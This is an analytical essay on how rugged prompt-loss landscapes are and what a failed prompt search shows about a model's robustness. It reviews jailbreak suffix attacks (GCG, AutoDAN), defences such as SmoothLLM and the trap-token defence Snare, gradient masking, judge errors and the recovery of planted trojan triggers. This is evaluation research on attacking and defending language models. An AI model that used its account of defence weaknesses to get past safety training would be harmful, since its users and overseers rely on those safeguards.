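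A smooth landscape doesn't guarantee a useful gradient. In the toy model with $K=0$, the contributions are unrelated to the embeddings, so a gradient with respect to the embeddings could only rank tokens at random. A high correlation also doesn't mean that swaps have small effects. If losses have a standard deviation of 2 and neighbours have a correlation of 0.95, the losses of neighbours still typically differ by about 0.6.

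### The semivariogram

Prompts that people or programs write rarely differ by exactly one token, so studies of such prompts usually measure distance by passing each whole text through an embedding model. To see how scores vary with distance, one can use the semivariogram, a tool from geostatistics. For each distance $d$, it takes all the pairs of prompts about that far apart and computes half the mean squared difference of their scores:

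$$\gamma(d)=\frac{1}{2|P_d|}\sum_{(i,j)\in P_d}(a_i-a_j)^2.$$

Here $P_d$ is the set of pairs, $|P_d|$ is their number, and $a_i$ is the score of prompt $i$. If the scores have the same mean and variance $\sigma^2$ everywhere, then $\gamma(d)=\sigma^2(1-\rho(d))$. The curve starts low if similar prompts have similar scores, and it levels off at $\sigma^2$ once the prompts are far enough apart that their scores are unrelated.

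The table shows four prompts with two invented sets of losses. The first two prompts are close to each other, as are the last two, and all other pairs are far apart.

| Prompt | Losses, smooth case | Losses, rugged case |
|---|---|---|
| Name a way to aerate soil. | 2 | 2 |
| Name one way to aerate soil. | 3 | 6 |
| What loosens packed earth? | 6 | 3 |
| What loosens hard earth? | 7 | 7 |

In the smooth case, the losses in each close pair differ by 1, so $\gamma$ at the short distance is 0.5. The four distant pairs differ by 4, 5, 3 and 4, which gives a mean square of 16.5 and a $\gamma$ of 8.25 at the long distance. In the rugged case, the same four losses give a $\gamma$ of 8 at the short distance and 4.5 at the long one. The curve falls here only because there are few pairs. With many prompts and unrelated losses, it would be flat.

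One could also estimate the correlation directly, by multiplying the deviations of two scores from the overall mean, but this is misleading when the prompts form clusters. In the smooth case above, the direct estimate for the distant pairs is −0.94, which wrongly suggests that rewording a question tends to move its loss from one side of the mean to the other. The semivariogram avoids such negative values, but clusters affect it too. Of its value of 8.25 at the long distance, 8 comes from the difference between the two clusters' average losses. The distance at which the curve rises can therefore reflect how far apart the clusters are.

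### Ruggedness among optimised prompts

Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, computed semivariograms for prompts from three automatic searches. These searches don't use gradients. A language model rewrites the instructions for a task, the program measures how accurately another model (DeepSeek-V3.1) then does the task, and the two best prompts survive to the next round. Zhu and colleagues collected every prompt that had been among the best two at some point and fitted the curve

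$$\gamma(d)=c_0+c_1\big(1-e^{-d/a}\big).$$

The constant $c_0$ represents measurement noise, and $a$ is the correlation length, measured in cosine distance (one minus the cosine of the angle between two text embeddings). The fit implies a correlation of $e^{-d/a}$ once the noise is removed.

| Task | Prompts | Correlation length $a$ | Correlation at distance 0.1 | Correlation at distance 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
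| Turning descriptions into financial formulas | 85 | 0.174 | 0.56 | 0.18 |
| Multi-step tasks in everyday apps | 58 | 0.180 | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| Labelling entities in financial text | 96 | 0.663 | 0.86 | 0.64 |

So the labelling task had a much smoother landscape than the other two. The correlation between accuracies is still 0.37 at distance $a$ and falls to 0.05 only at three times that distance, although Zhu and colleagues describe $a$ as the distance at which accuracies become effectively uncorrelated. They give 95% bootstrap intervals for the points of each semivariogram, but not for $a$. Thirteen of the labelling prompts were too long for the embedding model, but when they left these out, $a$ changed only from 0.66 to 0.64.

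Ruggedness didn't determine which search worked best. The formula and app tasks have almost the same correlation length, but the most elaborate search worked best on formulas and a genetic algorithm worked best on apps. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to the kinds of errors the model made on each task. It could also be due to chance, since the best of their three searches beat the second best by at most one percentage point on every task, and the test sets had only 168 to 441 items.

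These correlation lengths don't transfer to token-swap search. The scores are accuracies averaged over 90 to 1,000 training examples, which hides much of the change in loss on any one target. The prompts are fluent instructions that had already passed a selection step, and removing bad prompts usually lowers the correlation among the rest. Zhu and colleagues' argument that prompt landscapes have local structure assumes that no method searches the raw space of token sequences. GCG does search that space, so their argument doesn't cover it.

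How the correlation changes with distance also depends on which prompts are compared. Hintze (2025), in *Characterizing Fitness Landscape Structures in Prompt Engineering*, asked Llama 3.2 whether statements contained an error, such as the wrong dynasty for the Great Wall of China, and compared two collections of prompts. The first contained 1,024 versions of a single template, each asking the model to watch for a different combination of ten kinds of error. The second contained 1,000 prompts generated by a program that rewards novelty. The correlation decreased steadily with distance among the template prompts but peaked at an intermediate distance among the novel ones. Hintze interprets the peak as a sign of a rugged landscape with structure at several levels.

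Hintze concludes that ruggedness depends on which prompts are sampled and isn't a fixed property of the task. However, the comparison is not fully direct, because the two collections cover different distances. Template prompts were between 0.002 and 0.385 apart, while no two novel prompts were closer than 0.102, so the novel collection contains no information about very small edits. The template prompts' accuracy also clustered around 0.5, about what guessing would give.

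### Jumps that a model should make

A good model can have a rugged landscape. In *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024) used the prompt "T is larger than 42. True or False?" with different whole numbers in place of T. For each possible boundary between two numbers, they compared the model's outputs for the three numbers below it with the outputs for the three above. They scored each boundary by the average probability that an ideal classifier, shown one output, would assign to the correct side, rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and certainty scores 1. If a model answers "True" 10% of the time below the boundary and 90% of the time above it, the score is 0.64.

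For Mistral-7B-Instruct and a chat-tuned Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, the measure was close to zero almost everywhere, with a clear peak at 42. In the invented example above, changing 41 to 43 would lower the loss on the target "True" by 2.2. This abrupt change would be correct, even though the edit is very small.

The base models, which had no instruction tuning, showed no peak. Their landscape is smoother along this line of prompts because they don't do the task. (A peak alone doesn't prove that a model orders numbers correctly, since a model that always gave the opposite answer would have the same peak.)

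Arnold and colleagues then used the bare number as the whole prompt. All the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021, although there's no reason for text after these two numbers to differ much. The Pythia tokenizer encodes numbers just below 2021 as one token, and 2021 and the numbers just after it as two. The Llama and Mistral tokenizers don't treat common numbers differently from rare ones, and those models had no peak there, which supports the explanation that tokenization causes it. In a search that works with text, changing 2020 to 2021 would be an ordinary small edit, but it adds a token to the prompt.

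The Mistral models and the base Llama 3 had a smaller peak around 2023 and 2024. These models came out in those years, so their training data contain little or nothing about later dates. The peak could count as competence or as an artefact, depending on how one wants the model to handle such dates.

### Long prompts that differ in a few tokens

For long prompts there is a mathematical result in the other direction. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, proved that changing a small enough share of a prompt's tokens hardly changes the next-token prediction. Let $T(\alpha)$ be the probabilities that the model gives to the next token after prompt $\alpha$. For every tolerance $\varepsilon>0$ there is a share $\delta>0$ such that

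$$\|T(\alpha)-T(\beta)\|\le\varepsilon$$

for any two prompts $\alpha$ and $\beta$ that have the same length and the same last token and differ in at most a share $\delta$ of their positions. The value of $\delta$ depends on the model and on $\varepsilon$, but not on the length of the prompts.

The theorem applies to transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions. All their components must be continuous, which excludes mixture-of-experts models that switch experts abruptly. Their position encodings must stay within a fixed bound, as the widely used rotary encoding does. The condition on the last token is easy to meet in a chat because every prompt ends with the same marker that opens the model's turn.

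The proof uses the fact that attention is an average. Before the softmax divides by their sum, the attention weights in such a model lie between two positive constants, $c$ and $C$. In a prompt of $n$ tokens, one changed token therefore gets at most a share

$$\frac{C}{C+(n-1)\,c}$$

of the average at the last position, and this goes to zero as the prompt grows. Early positions are harder to deal with. The second position averages over only two tokens, so changing the first token can change it a great deal. Pasten and colleagues show that positions affected this strongly make up only a small share of a long prompt, so the next layer can average them out as well.

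The guarantee may hold only for extremely long prompts. If attention scores can differ by up to 2, then $C/c=e^2$, and no single token can have more than 1% of the weight once the prompt is about 730 tokens long. If they can differ by up to 10, the guarantee requires about 2.2 million tokens. The bound that Castin, Ablin and Peyré gave for prompts of any length contains the same kind of exponential, and by their measurements, scores could differ by much more than 10.

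Pasten and colleagues gave models a sequence of 190 zeros to continue, then changed some of the zeros to ones, but never the last zero. With one change, none of the 100 random variants altered the next token in any model they tested. With nine changes, almost every model still continued with a zero. Changes near the end of the sequence had the most effect, and changes near the beginning had almost none.

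Zero is also the sensible prediction for a sequence with only a few ones, so this stability doesn't show that the models can't react. A more informative test replaced the softmax with one that multiplies the attention scores by a quantity proportional to $\log n$, and this made the models considerably more sensitive to the same changes. The theorem doesn't cover this version, because a token whose score exceeds the others' by a fixed amount can then keep a constant share of the weight however long the prompt gets.

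The experiment also recorded only the most probable token. Suppose a change to the prompt raises the probability of "1" from 0.0001 to 0.01. The model still continues with "0", but the loss on the target "1" falls by 4.6. The theorem extends to the target loss because the logits are also a continuous function of the final vector. However, $\delta$ may have to be far smaller for an improbable target.

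### Many edits that don't matter and a few that do

Pasten and colleagues also tested a change that should alter a model's answer. They took 100 Python functions, added a one-token syntax error to a copy of each (for instance, "for" instead of an equals sign), and asked models whether each version would compile. Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave different answers to the two versions for only 21% of the functions, and phi-4 for none. Even the reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini made errors in at least 20% of cases.

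This is the reverse of the number experiment, where the better models had the sharper jump. Here the landscape is too smooth, and the larger Gemma models, which reacted more often, were closer to correct. A model could also miss a syntax error because it checks code badly, so the theorem may not be the reason. Inserting the same error into longer and longer prompts would help separate the two explanations.

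The theorem and the jump at 42 are compatible because attention can concentrate on a few tokens. In a prompt of 100 tokens, a token whose score is 10 above all the others gets 99.6% of an attention head's weight, and each of the others gets less than 0.005%. Swapping one of those 99 for another low-scoring token barely changes the head's output, but replacing the important token, or introducing another with an equally high score, can change it completely. In the question about 42, the number to be compared is the important token, while removing a full stop would probably have no effect.

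An average over all swaps does not show this unevenness. Suppose 98% of swaps change the loss by 0.1 and 2% change it by 5, in a landscape where losses have a variance of 4. Half the mean squared difference is then about 0.25, and the correlation between neighbours is 0.94. The correlation would be the same if every swap changed the loss by 0.71. But in the uneven landscape, a batch of 512 random swaps contains about ten large changes, and the search makes progress only if some of them are improvements. A gradient that correctly predicted all the small changes but missed the large ones would be almost useless. Uneven effects could also contribute to the large differences between restarts in *ADAPT*, because a run that finds a rare good swap early continues from a much better prompt.

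A semivariogram of the target loss itself would need only forward passes. One could replace 1, 2, 5 or 10 random tokens in a prompt and record the losses of a thousand variants at each distance. Recording the full distribution of loss changes, not just the mean square, would show how uneven the effects are. The result would depend on the starting prompt, since prompts found by adversarial search are often much more brittle than ordinary text.

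### Formatting and the scoring method

The best-known evidence that small edits have large effects comes from formatting. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the capitals, separators and spacing around labels such as "Passage" and "Answer" without changing the content. They sampled ten formats for each of 53 tasks, with worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy differed between the best and worst formats by a median of 7.5 percentage points, and by up to 76 points for LLaMA-2-13B. Larger models, more examples and instruction tuning didn't remove the effect.

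The difference between the best and worst formats overstates the effect of a typical edit, and it grows as more formats are tested. If accuracies are roughly normally distributed, the best and worst of ten formats are about three standard deviations apart, so a median difference of 7.5 points corresponds to a standard deviation of only 2.4. Changing the format could still change which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least 2 points with one format, the order reversed by at least 2 points with another format 14% of the time.

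Part of the effect may come from how researchers score the answers. Sclar and colleagues mostly counted an answer as correct if the model gave it a higher probability than the other permitted answers. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared two kinds of scoring, this one and programs that look for an answer in a fixed form, with using a second language model to judge whether the response means the same as the correct answer. The study tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each.

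The difference was greatest for Gemma-2 on a set of school science questions. When answers were scored by probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 0.17 for the judged accuracies, which is impossible for 12 values with that standard deviation and is probably a misprint for 0.017.) The average rank correlation between templates for four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92 with the judge. On mathematics problems, where the scoring program recognised equivalent expressions, its results were about as stable as the judge's.

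This doesn't show that the variation Sclar and colleagues found was an artefact, because Hua and colleagues used newer, instruction-tuned models and different prompt changes, and didn't rescore the earlier experiments.

*JudgeSense* (2026) points out that the judge is also a language model with a prompt, so it might add some sensitivity of its own. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) compared two equivalent judging prompts on ten questions. GPT-4o-mini preferred the same response under both prompts on eight questions and GPT-4.1-mini on seven, but ten questions are too few for a reliable rate. In *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), changing the format of the judging prompt shifted agreement with the reference by more than 5 points for one combination of judge and tested model, while changing the sampling temperature shifted it by at most 0.6 points. For another combination, the effect of format differed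 in size and, on hard queries, in direction.

Hua and colleagues gave their judge models the correct answer, which made the task easier because the models only had to recognise it. Replacing Gemini 2.0 Flash with GPT-4o-mini as the judge hardly changed the results, and people who checked a sample mostly agreed with the judge.

In the human check, 27% of the questions were answered correctly with some of the 12 templates and incorrectly with others. On a set of graduate-level science questions, this share was 48%. Such changes largely cancel in a benchmark's average accuracy, but not in a prompt search, which usually works on one question or a few.

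A search on the target loss also uses the kind of score that Hua and colleagues criticise. If a template makes the model write "The answer is B" instead of "B", a judge would score both answers the same, but the loss on the target "B" rises, just as it did with the answer "With a fork" in the gardening example. This jump is an artefact for someone measuring accuracy, but it is a real change in the loss that the search minimises.

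## What a failed search says about a model's robustness

Evaluators use prompt search to test whether a safety-trained model can be made to give answers that its training should prevent. When the search finds nothing, there may be no prompt that breaks the model, or there may be many that the search missed because it got stuck or followed a misleading gradient.

*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models to Input Sequence Variations* defines the robustness of a model $f$ in terms of the worst attack in a set $\mathfrak A$ of permitted ones. This 2026 study writes it as

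$$1-\sup_{a\in\mathfrak A}\operatorname{Risk}(a,f).$$

An evaluator can't try all of these attacks, so a test gives only an upper limit on robustness. If the best attack tried has a risk of 0.03, robustness is at most 0.97 but could be zero.

How much a failed search should reassure us depends on how often the search finds a weakness when one exists. Suppose half of all models have a weakness, and the search finds it 30% of the time. A failed search then lowers the probability of a weakness from 50% to only 41%. If the search found 90% of weaknesses, a failure would lower the probability to 9%.

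### Masked gradients in image classifiers

Researchers met this problem earlier in image classifiers. A slight change to an image can make a classifier mislabel it, and attackers find such changes by following the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. Some defences cause gradient masking, meaning that they make this gradient useless to attackers although slight changes can still fool the classifier.

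Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single machine learning conference and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They circumvented six of these completely and one partially, within the limits on image changes that each defence's designers had set. Four of the seven had 0% accuracy under the new attacks.

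The remedy depended on what had made the gradient unreliable. If a defence included a step without a useful derivative, such as cleaning up the image, the attack ran that step normally but ignored it when computing the gradient. PEZ similarly computes a gradient at rounded tokens and applies it to a continuous prompt. If a defence changed its input at random, the attack averaged the gradient over many random changes.

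They also list warning signs of masking, such as when random sampling finds harmful changes that a gradient attack misses, or when attacks without access to the gradient do better than attacks with it. These signs are harder to interpret for language models, because random candidates can do about as well as gradient-chosen ones on a fixed target. A weak gradient therefore doesn't show that a defence has masked it, so evaluators need to run the same search on the undefended model. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree, which suits this comparison better than a yes-or-no test.

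Language-model defences that standard searches almost never got past have also failed later against better-informed searches.

### SmoothLLM and brittle prompts

Prompts found by a search often stop working after small changes, and *SmoothLLM* (Robey, Wong and colleagues, 2023) uses this as a defence. The paper mainly considers attacks that add a string of characters, called a suffix, to the end of a request the model would normally refuse. GCG's suffixes succeeded 98% of the time on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Replacing a random 10% of each suffix's characters reduced both rates to below 1%.

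SmoothLLM makes $N$ copies of the whole prompt and randomly changes a share $q$ of the characters in each. It runs the model on every copy, judges whether each answer is one the model should have refused to give, and takes a majority vote. It then returns one of the answers that match the majority.

Robey and colleagues also give a certificate, a formula for the probability that the defence works. They assume that a suffix is *k-unstable*, meaning that it fails exactly when at least $k$ of its characters have changed. If $\alpha$ is the probability that a random copy changes at least $k$ characters of the suffix, the defence succeeds with probability

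$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\alpha^t(1-\alpha)^{N-t}.$$

For example, prompts in the Llama 2 experiments averaged 168 characters, including a suffix that averaged 95. With $q=10\%$, each copy of a prompt with these lengths has 16 replaced characters, about nine of them in the suffix. If $k=8$, then $\alpha$ is about 0.78, and a vote over ten copies raises the probability of success to about 99%.

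The certificate applies only to brittle prompts. It doesn't cover prompts that still work when they contain typing errors, as most ordinary sentences do, so it can't certify that the model itself is robust.

Even for GCG's suffixes, the assumption is too strict. Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025) found in *Towards Realistic Guarantees* that the attack success rate declines gradually as more characters change. For random replacements on Llama 2, they fitted the curve $0.292e^{-0.376k}+0.013$, where $k$ is the number of characters changed. The fitted rate is about 4% after six changes and levels off at 1.3%. Part of that remaining 1.3% could be judging error, since Robey and colleagues noticed that some judges count a model's complaint about meaningless input as a successful attack.

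Kumarappan and Mehrotra therefore allow a suffix to still work with probability up to $\varepsilon$ after $k$ or more changes. This multiplies the lower bound on $\alpha$ by $1-\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, the guarantee in the example falls from 99% to about 95%.

The repair also has a weakness, because $\varepsilon$ describes a single suffix but is estimated from an average over many. Suppose 10% of altered copies succeed. If every suffix works in a tenth of its copies, a vote over ten copies stops nearly all of them. But if a tenth of the suffixes work in every copy, the vote stops none of those, and the attack still succeeds 10% of the time. The tests also covered only models with 7 billion parameters and assumed an attacker who doesn't adapt to the defence.

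Robey and colleagues did try an adaptive attack, running GCG on a differentiable stand-in for SmoothLLM, but the resulting suffixes were no stronger than ordinary ones. However, this is also a failed search, and the stand-in may have guided it poorly. Du, Fang and colleagues (2026) later reported in *Snare* that SmoothLLM cut GCG's average success on three models from 35% to 4%. It cut the success of AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, only from 46% to 38%.

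### Snare and harmless local minima

Du and colleagues' own defence, Snare, fine-tunes a model so that searches go astray. It uses a set of rare tokens as traps and trains the model to make them attractive to a search. Let $s_v$ be the one-hot gradient's entry for token $v$, so that a low value looks promising. For a trap token $v^*$, the training adds the penalty

$$\max\Big(0,\;s_{v^*}-\min_{v\ne v^*}s_v+\delta\Big).$$

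The penalty is zero only if the trap's score is at least $\delta = 0.19$ lower than every other token's. If the trap scores −0.10 and the lowest score among the other tokens is −0.25, the penalty is 0.34. Training reduces the penalty by moving the trap to the top of the ranking, so that GCG will shortlist it.

A second penalty makes prompts with traps score better than their neighbours, which should create local minima. A third trains the model to give harmless answers that don't sound like refusals when a trap is present. This produces false successes in attacks that stop as soon as the refusal phrases disappear. On two of the three models tested, all of AutoDAN's reported successes were false, and on the third 96% were.

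Snare is thus designed to mislead the gradient, but it may or may not also remove the model's weaknesses. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded, averaged over three models with 100 requests each. "Untraced" counts only successes without a trap token in the prompt. Probe is Zhao and colleagues' faster version of GCG, JSAA is a random search by simulated annealing, and Transfer is designed to produce prompts that also work on other models.

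| Attack | Undefended | Snare, all successes | Snare, untraced |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 35 | 3 | 2 |
| Probe | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| AutoDAN | 46 | 1 | 0.3 |
| JSAA | 85 | 5 | 2 |
| Transfer | 69 | 30 | 0 |
| Average | 53 | 8 | 1 |

Du and colleagues report the fall from 53% to 1%, but they count a traced success as a failure. A trace doesn't stop the model from answering. To do that, an operator would have to block every prompt that contains a trap, and for Vicuna at least a tenth of ordinary instructions contain one. The rate is 8% when traced successes are included. Against Transfer it is 30%, compared with 17% for SmoothLLM.

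Some of the improvement seems real. The prompts that Transfer found on the original models all failed on the defended ones, and a misleading gradient can't explain this because the prompts already existed. JSAA doesn't use gradients either, yet its success rate fell from 85% to 5%. However, traps in the loss itself could still have misled JSAA, and any fine-tuning might break prompts optimised for the original weights.

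The tests against informed attackers are weaker. They used only GCG on Qwen-2.5-7B, and it never succeeded, even when it avoided all the traps or ran for 4,000 steps. But GCG succeeded on only 16% of 25 sampled requests even on the undefended model. It also checked only 64 candidates per step, and a poor gradient does the most harm when batches are small. The average loss was still falling, from 1.19 after 1,000 steps to 0.95 after 4,000.

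It isn't clear that the traps caused these failures. Only 24% of GCG's final prompts contained a trap, and success stayed at zero when Du and colleagues removed any one or two of the four trap penalties, including the one on gradient scores. Fine-tuning a copy of the model on the same requests without traps would show how much the traps contribute. The evidence suggests that Snare removes some failures, but we can't tell from it how many others Snare only makes harder to find.

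### Tests in embedding space

One way to avoid a hard token search is to optimise the prompt's vectors directly and skip the rounding. Every text is also a sequence of vectors, so the lowest loss over continuous prompts $P$ can't be higher than the lowest loss over texts $x$ of the same length:

$$\inf_P \mathcal L(P)\;\le\;\min_x\mathcal L(x).$$

If the best continuous prompt has a high loss, every text prompt does too. In practice, gradient descent may miss the best continuous prompt, so a failed continuous search doesn't prove that the model is robust. But it is better evidence of robustness than a failed token search, because continuous prompts are usually much easier to optimise.

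A successful attack with optimised vectors is harder to interpret, because there may be no text that has the same effect. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) optimised vectors that keep a model from finishing its answer. These vectors often stopped working when they were moved by less than the distance to the nearest tokens. Evaluators should also report how many vectors they optimised and how far these could move, because an attack with enough vectors and few enough limits on them might break every model.

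Embedding-space tests may still show which models are easier to break with text. In *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation*, Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues (2025) compared three quick tests with six text attacks on 33 models, mostly with fewer than 10 billion parameters. Together, the attacks tried 727 prompts for each of 300 harmful requests, which counted as a success if any one prompt worked. The attacks took about 29 minutes per request on one processor, compared with five seconds for the embedding-space test.

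The three quick tests were embedding-space attacks, asking the harmful question directly, and starting the model's answer for it. They predicted the results well, with a best linear correlation of 0.87. Embedding-space attacks generally gave a better linear fit than direct questions, but direct questions ranked models from different families better, with a rank correlation of 0.94 compared with 0.79 and 0.90 for the other two tests. Direct questions need a larger sample because they rarely succeed. If a model answers 2% of them, there is a 36% chance that none of 50 questions will succeed.

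These correlations compare whole models, so they don't show that an embedding-space attack that succeeds on one request has a counterpart in text. Many of the 33 models were variants of Llama 3 8B, so the study provides less independent evidence than 33 unrelated models would. If developers train a model against embedding-space attacks, those attacks may also become a less informative test of its robustness. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding-space attacks with attacks made of real text during training. Evaluators should likewise test with both.

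### What evaluators should do and report

Evaluators should first check that their search can succeed. They can choose a harmless target, such as "Use a fork", for which they already know a good prompt, such as an instruction to repeat the phrase, and start the search from random tokens. If the search can't get close to the known prompt's loss with a prompt of the same length, its failure on a harmful target is little evidence that the model is robust. A search that passes this check could still miss prompts that produce harmful targets, because safety training may make those targets harder to reach.

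They should also run the search on the undefended model. Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, argue that a defence should be judged by how much it adds to the model's existing safety. In Du and colleagues' experiments, GCG succeeded on only 7% of requests on the undefended LLaMA-3-8B, so no defence could have lowered its success rate on that model by more than seven percentage points.

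Rerunning the search with random candidates in place of the gradient's shortlist shows whether the gradient helps on the model being tested. If it doesn't, the failed test was effectively a random search. Both versions also need several restarts. If a search succeeds in 10% of runs, a single run will fail 90% of the time, but 20 independent runs will all fail only 12% of the time.

Evaluators should report the budget as the number of prompts checked, because the amount of work in a step varies widely. Over 500 steps, GCG checks 32,000 prompts with 64 candidates per step and 256,000 with the common setting of 512. Evaluators can also find stronger attacks in the same search by testing the model's answers to intermediate prompts, as Beyer and colleagues did, since the prompt with the lowest target loss isn't always the most effective. They should score the final prompt after decoding it to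 text and tokenising it again.

Judging errors can make a model look safer or less safe than it is. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that changing the style of an answer could make a judge miss a larger share of harmful answers, by up to 24 percentage points. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) had people check automated judges' verdicts on adversarial tests and found that the judges did no better on average than a coin flip. Some reported improvements in attacks could therefore be judging errors. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) also lists small datasets and inconsistent methods as sources of noise. People should check a sample of the answers, including those the judge called harmless.

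When a model acts as an agent, checking only its final answer isn't enough to judge its robustness. Mia and colleagues found that a defence could filter out an unsafe answer while the agent's planning, memory or use of tools remained unsafe.

If a search finds no successful prompt, evaluators should report "not found" and describe the search, for instance "not found in 20 runs of 256,000 prompts each". Calling the model "robust" would claim more than the test can show. If the search fails on all of 100 randomly chosen requests, the 95% upper limit on its success rate for similar requests is about 3%. That limit applies only to the search used, and a better search could succeed much more often.

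### Looking for planted triggers

Audits for hidden behaviour have the same problem, and even a successful search can mislead an auditor. A model has a trojan if someone has trained it to produce a certain output in response to a secret trigger. *Trojan Detection in Large Language Models* (Maloyan, Verma and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition to recover such triggers. The organisers planted 1,000 triggers in a Pythia model, ten for each of 100 target texts. Competitors received all the targets and the triggers for 20 targets, and had to find the triggers for the other 80.

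The organisers scored whether the submitted strings produced the targets and how closely they matched the planted triggers. Producing the targets was much easier. The best methods scored only about 0.16 out of 1 for matching, about the same as randomly sampling sentences similar to the known triggers. The searches had found other strings that also produced the targets.

This is unsurprising given the number of possible prompts. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about $10^{94}$ prompts of 20 tokens. If only one in $10^{80}$ produced a target, about $10^{14}$ prompts would still do so, and only ten of them would be planted. So finding a string that produces a suspicious output doesn't show that anyone planted it. Maloyan and colleagues suggest comparing the original and fine-tuned models to distinguish planted strings from the rest. If a string also works on the original model,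 the fine-tuning can't be why it works.

Failing to find a trigger is weak evidence that there is none. If a model responds only to a complete five-token trigger, the target loss doesn't indicate whether a search is getting closer. There are about $3\times10^{23}$ possible triggers of that length, and a search of 256,000 prompts covers about one in $10^{18}$ of them. Most auditors also don't know the target text, which makes their task harder than the competitors'. Maloyan and colleagues report that finding a trigger for one target was much faster when the search started from a known trigger for another, so information about how someone planted the trojans may help an auditor more than a longer search.
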